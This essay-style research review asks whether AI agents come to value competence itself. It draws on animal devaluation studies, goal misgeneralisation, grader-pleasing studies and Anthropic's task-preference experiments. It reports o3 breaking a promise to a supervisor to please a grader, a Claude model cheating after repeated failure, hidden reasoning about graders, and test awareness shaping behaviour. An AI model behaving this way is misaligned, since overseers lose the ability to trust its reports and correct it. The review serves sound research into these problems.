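Finally, the experimenter can offer the agent a tool that does the job. Chess players keep studying even though a phone can beat them, and people who love crosswords don't look up the answers. An agent that only needed a file converted would use a ready-made converter. This test is harder to interpret for software than for people, because an agent might count the converter among its own abilities. Declining the tool would therefore be stronger evidence that the agent wants to be skilled than using it would be evidence that it doesn't.

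### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists have long used a version of the file-format test, called outcome devaluation, on animals. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. Then, away from the lever, they made some of the rats ill after they ate the lever pellets, until those rats refused them. Other rats learned to refuse the free pellets. When the rats returned to the lever, those that disliked the lever pellets pressed it less than the others did.

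The lever produced no pellets during this final test, so the rats could not have learned from the test that pressing now led to something nasty. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought this pellet and that this pellet was now bad, which means that pressing was a means to the pellet.

Adams found in 1982 that longer training could change this. Rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing were sensitive to devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing for food they would no longer eat. Psychologists call the second kind of pressing a habit. (People seem harder to train in this way. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.)

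A rat that keeps pressing a lever has not necessarily come to value pressing it. Similarly, an agent that kept practising after skill stopped earning reward might want competence for its own sake, or might only have a habit. To help distinguish these, the experimenter could let the agent learn that its exercises contain errors, so that practising them no longer improves its skill.

| What the agent has learned | Skill no longer pays | Practice no longer builds skill |
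|---|---|---|
| To want competence | Keeps practising | Stops, or looks for better exercises |
| To use competence for something else | Stops | Stops |
| A habit of practising, or a liking for the exercises | Keeps practising | Keeps practising |

The test works only if the agent can detect the change. The robot arm has no way to do so, because its network never receives the reward. With its weights fixed, the arm would behave exactly as before if engineers switched off the critic. For the same reason, if an agent trained with a curiosity bonus kept exploring after the bonus was removed, that would be weak evidence about its goals, because its network might have received no information that would change its behavior.

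Never Give Up, a game-playing system DeepMind published in 2020, trains one network with many different weightings of an exploration bonus and gives the network the current weighting as an input. When the weighting is zero, the network plays for the game's score. Its exploration therefore depends on an input it is given, unlike a person's curiosity.

In other systems, the training program produces the exploration. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and the training program added random noise to its move choices so that it would try unfamiliar moves. DeepMind left the noise out in matches. AlphaZero became much stronger than any human player, but it never had a choice about whether to practise. This shows that an agent can become extremely skilled without wanting to, but not whether an agent would practise if it had the choice.

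### Agents that kept pursuing a means

Experiments in 2022 on game-playing agents come closer to devaluation. In one, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it earned reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it used these abilities for something other than the rewarded goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

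The coin experiment shows that an agent can learn the wrong target. Another of Langosco's experiments is more relevant to mastery because the agent's mistaken target was a means to reward. The agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were more keys than chests, and the agent kept collecting keys it could never use. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed at the edge of the screen.

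Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind found a similar pattern in a game where agents collected apples while monsters chased them. A shield protected an agent from an attack but was worth nothing in itself. Agents trained on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the last monster had gone. Agents trained on longer episodes had more experience without monsters and learned to switch to apples.

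These agents could see that the monsters had gone or that the chests had run out, which is information the robot arm lacks. They also found keys and shields in new places, which takes more than repeating a fixed series of movements. The experiments support the claim that training can make an agent pursue a means after it has stopped being useful. They are weaker evidence that the agents valued keys or shields as ends, because useless keys were too rare in training to teach the network when to ignore a key.

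An agent could similarly learn to pursue skill by mistake, since developers seldom give it work where getting better doesn't help. But an agent trained on many short jobs would often find that practice wasn't worth the time, and might learn to check whether it was worthwhile. Skill is also harder to pursue by mistake than a key, because a key is a coloured shape on the screen, while an agent has to work out how skilled it is from its own results.

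### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In their study of reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues cite the coin-collecting agent as an early case of a model producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons. They are concerned with one wrong reason in particular, pleasing the grader. Their contrastive test, described in the previous section, resembles outcome devaluation. Outside the task itself, they change what a model believes about the consequences of an action, and then they check whether it still acts the same way.

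To instil each new belief, the researchers trained the model further on about 4,600 invented memos, news articles and academic papers. They didn't put the belief in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents described what the grader or another authority wanted, but never how AI models behaved, since the model might have copied that behaviour.

Early attempts that described only one authority failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Describing two authorities with opposite preferences removed this ambiguity. Højmark and colleagues then checked the method on three models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each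 time.

Let $R_1$ be the rate of some behaviour in the copy that believes the grader favours it, and $R_2$ the rate in the copy that believes the other authority does. The main measure for coding style is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Using odds this way keeps the measure from shrinking when a rate is already close to 0 or 1.

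In o3's run without safety training, the tendency to side with the grader grew on average across 14 coding evaluations. Results changed comparatively little during training when the documents instead set users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against one another. In another experiment, the open model gpt-oss-120b moved 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests moved 86 points.

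The most revealing test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing a coding task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completed tasks and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, but only 9 per cent of the time when these preferences were reversed. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The difference in log-odds between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 in the earlier version to 4.2 in the later one.

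This result also bears on competence, which can mean completing a difficult task. If the late version had wanted to complete tasks for their own sake, it should have kept breaking the promise whatever the grader rewarded. Instead, it mostly gave up the task once it believed the grader preferred honesty. Its success at the task looks like the rat's lever-pressing before the habit formed, a means the agent drops when the outcome loses its value.

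The results could be read in other ways. The documents mention honesty so often that they may have made the model more honest in general. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is why both beliefs lowered the earlier version's rate of broken promises. A model could also like completing tasks but like pleasing the grader more. The experiment did not measure whether the model wanted to improve. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model trained on ever harder problems must have learned to value solving them.

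### Claude's choices between tasks

Anthropic has come closest to measuring a preference for difficult tasks. It first looked at task preferences in its welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4. Its later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released in April only to selected partners, describes a much larger study.

Anthropic used a language model to generate 3,600 tasks. It based 3,170 of them on the kinds of request that people really make, such as coding, writing and analysis. The other 430 covered unusual subjects, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore a topic of its own choosing. Claude saw two tasks at a time and had to complete whichever it preferred. After 50 rounds, Anthropic gave each task an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. On the usual scale, the probability that Claude picks task $A$ over task $B$ is

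$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A task rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64 per cent of the time. A separate language model scored every task on seven qualities, including difficulty, from 0 for looking up a single word to 10 for research.

The best predictors of Claude's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. The link with difficulty seemed to grow stronger in more capable models and was strongest in Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also the only model whose preferences had a statistically significant positive correlation with agency, roughly the amount of freedom a task allows.

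Something other than difficulty may have attracted Claude. Across the tasks, difficulty had a correlation of 0.83 with complexity and 0.76 with novelty. Suppose Claude cared only about complexity, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.4 with complexity. Its ratings would then also have a correlation of about 0.33 (0.4 × 0.83) with difficulty. Anthropic cautiously interprets the result as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones.

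Anthropic's follow-up experiments support the view that Mythos Preview prefers complex and novel tasks. The model favored inventing musical, mathematical or ecological systems as strongly as inventing languages. When Anthropic reduced the language task to making a simple vocabulary list, much of that preference disappeared. In one example, the model chose to design an immersive artwork about an animal's senses rather than a cheap water filter, although it judged the filter more useful.

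Claude's preferences were fairly stable. Anthropic reworded the question in several ways, such as asking which task seemed most enjoyable or telling Claude that other agents would do the leftover tasks, and the resulting rankings correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.89. Asking which task was most helpful produced a ranking that correlated at only 0.48 with Claude's preferences, so Claude was not simply picking the tasks where it thought it could do the most good.

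Anthropic also measured patterns of activity that correspond to emotion words inside four models. In all four, preferred tasks were associated with patterns for high-arousal emotions. For Mythos Preview, the strongest were "awestruck" and "amazed", while "indifferent" was associated with tasks it avoided. Preference was only weakly linked to how pleasant the emotions were, and the link varied between models. If these patterns mean anything like what the words suggest, the models were more engaged by the tasks they preferred, but not reliably happier doing them.

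Claude gave up nothing by choosing the harder task, since it had to do one of the two anyway and lost no reward. The choice also couldn't make it more skilled in any lasting way, because its weights stayed fixed. At most, the study shows an interest in demanding work, which is closer to enjoying the use of a skill than to wanting to get better.

### The same preference in later models

Anthropic had refined the method by June. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, adds families of tasks that differ in only one quality. Claude chooses between each task and others from a fixed set. The slope for a quality is the average change in a task's win rate with each step up in that quality. For example, a slope of 0.03 for difficulty would mean that each step made Claude three percentage points more likely to choose the task.

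The appeal of a task rose more steeply with difficulty in Mythos 5 than in any other model tested, though only slightly more than in Mythos Preview. Since Anthropic tried to keep everything else constant, the earlier result was probably not due entirely to harder tasks being more novel or complex. In every model, however, appeal rose with difficulty only up to a point and fell for the hardest tasks.

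There was no such limit for generativity. The more a task called for inventing something instead of retrieving known information, the more Mythos 5 preferred it.

By September the preference for difficulty had weakened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports only a slight preference for harder tasks and a stronger dislike of the hardest ones. The preference for invention remained strong throughout the range. Mythos 5.1 also liked deciding what to produce and, slightly, how to do it.

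| Model, 2026 | Difficulty | Invention and freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Strongest correlation of the models tested | Significant positive correlation with agency |
| Mythos 5, June | Steepest slope of the models tested, with a fall on the hardest tasks | Steepest slope for generativity, with no upper limit |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Slight preference, with a larger fall on the hardest tasks | Strong preference for generativity and control over results |

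Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the successors to these models in November, describes further improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of their system card, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the welfare assessment, which gives no sign of a sharp change in what the models like.

Mythos 5.1 outperforms Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests but shows a weaker preference for hard tasks. This complicates the idea that greater ability brings a stronger preference for difficulty.

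### Why Claude might prefer difficult tasks

Claude may have learned the preference from people, who often write in praise of interesting problems and complain about dull ones. The hardest tasks appealed to it less, much as human players tend to like levels of medium difficulty. Mythos Preview's reasons also sound like a person's. For example, it defended the artwork about animal senses by citing Thomas Nagel, the philosopher who wrote about what it is like to be a bat.

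Imitation alone does not explain why related models have different tastes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, favoured debugging and mathematical proofs, while Mythos Preview favoured philosophy and invented worlds. They may have learned to imitate different kinds of people. Researchers could check this by measuring the preferences of a base model, which has learned from text but has not been through later training. This may be difficult, because when Anthropic interviewed the base model of Mythos 5 about its circumstances, the replies were much less coherent and sometimes drifted to unrelated subjects.

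Alternatively, reinforcement learning on hard problems may have made such problems attractive. This would explain why the preference at first grew with capability, and it fits Haiku 4.5's liking for debugging and proofs, whose results a grader can check. It fits Mythos Preview less well, because that model disliked simple, well-defined tasks and preferred open-ended ones with no single right answer, which are harder to grade automatically. Mythos 5's favourite tasks included both checkable and open-ended ones, such as a tricky graph theory problem and a scene for a role-playing game.

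If training on hard problems did have this effect, Claude might have learned to care about success more than difficulty. A more capable model can expect to succeed at harder tasks, but the hardest ones would still deter it. Anthropic also found that patterns associated with desperation and frustration rose in Mythos Preview when it repeatedly failed at a task, and sometimes appeared just before it cheated. An agent that wanted to be good at something would gain nothing by faking the result. Anthropic reports that nearly all the negative emotion Mythos 5.1 expressed in deployment came from failing at tasks.

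A wish to please the grader could produce the same reaction to failure, and Mythos 5 seems to track its grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Fable 5, the same underlying model, reasoned about graders without putting this into words, and did so more as training went on. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. So the model with the strongest measured preference for difficulty also had another motive for doing difficult tasks well. However, a grader would not obviously reward it for choosing the harder of two tasks, so a wish to please the grader explains the model's effort better than its choice of harder tasks.

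Character training offers a more direct explanation of the choice. Anthropic trains Claude to fit a constitution that lists curiosity among the traits it hopes Claude will have, and a curious character would prefer a new problem to a routine one. Such a character might also choose an artwork over a more useful water filter, which would be unexpected from training for helpfulness alone. Anthropic describes generativity as further from what it trains on than qualities like harmfulness, so the taste for invention would have to be a side effect of a more general character.

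Anthropic has a method for estimating which training examples contributed most to a given response. When it applied this method to Mythos Preview's frequent remarks about being uncertain of its own nature, many of the examples came from data on Claude's character. The same analysis of Claude's choices between tasks could show whether those choices come from character data, from difficult coding problems or from neither.

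The remaining explanation is that Claude has acquired competence as a goal. The studies are consistent with this explanation but do not require it. If Claude had this goal, we would expect it to show some preference for difficult tasks, but each of the other explanations predicts that too. We would also expect Claude to give up reward to improve, or to practise something it had no use for, but the task comparisons did not offer either choice.

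The details don't favour a competence goal. An agent that wanted to become more skilled should be most interested in tasks just beyond its ability, and it would have no reason to prefer inventing things to learning established ones. Like every model, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 favoured beneficial tasks over harmful ones. Both also preferred invention and having control over the result. Of the four meanings of competence, effectance is the closest to this preference, and White thought effectance required novelty. If training has given Claude a drive of its own, it may be more like a child's pleasure in making things than a musician's wish to play well.

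### Whether models have learned what to answer

All of this depends on taking a model's choices seriously, but developers may have trained how it answers questions about itself. When Anthropic interviewed the base model and three later stages of Mythos 5, a Claude model, about their circumstances and how they felt about their training, the three later stages said they could not tell whether they really accepted their situation or had learned to say so. Their firmest request was that Anthropic not train models to change honest reports about themselves.

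Mythos 5.1 said in 93.9 per cent of its interview responses that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic doubts that this shows advanced self-awareness and suggests that the training data may have included discussions of this problem. Three instances of the model read an early draft of the welfare assessment, and all objected to a passage arguing that their concern was not evidence that training had shaped their reports.

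If Anthropic's explanation is correct, what models say about themselves is even less reliable as evidence. A model that learned from text to doubt its own reports could also have learned from text to describe itself as curious or devoted to its craft. If a model said in an interview that it loved getting better at mathematics, that would be very weak evidence that it did.

Choices between tasks are somewhat better evidence, because the model has to do what it picks. Its task preferences also survived changes of wording better than some of its other preferences did. That stability shows only that they aren't noise, since preferences that developers had trained directly could be just as stable. In a separate test, Anthropic asked models to choose between a change to their own circumstances, such as being consulted about their training, and a small benefit to a user. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the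 change 47 per cent of the time when asked neutrally, 80 per cent when the prompt mentioned Anthropic's welfare team, and 90 per cent when it also mentioned that training might have taught models to undervalue their own welfare.

The reasons a model gives can also affect how we interpret its choices. When Mythos 5 chose a change to its circumstances, it argued 73 per cent of the time that the change would benefit users. When Anthropic excluded the responses that contained this argument, the rate at which Mythos 5 chose to have a say in its own deployment fell from 74 to 7 per cent, and the rate at which it chose to know basic facts about itself fell from 67 per cent to zero. Mythos 5 had mostly justified these changes as ways to benefit users, not as ends in themselves. The same analysis would be useful for difficult tasks, although a model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice.

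Claude may also choose differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. A language model produced these estimates by judging the Mythos models' internal activity. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does.

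The audits looked for misbehaviour, so the percentages may not apply to task preferences. But users rarely offer Claude two unrelated jobs and tell it the choice is its own, so the set-up is easy to recognise as a test. Researchers could learn more from choices that arise in ordinary work, such as whether an agent with a spare hour and a working file converter still writes its own.
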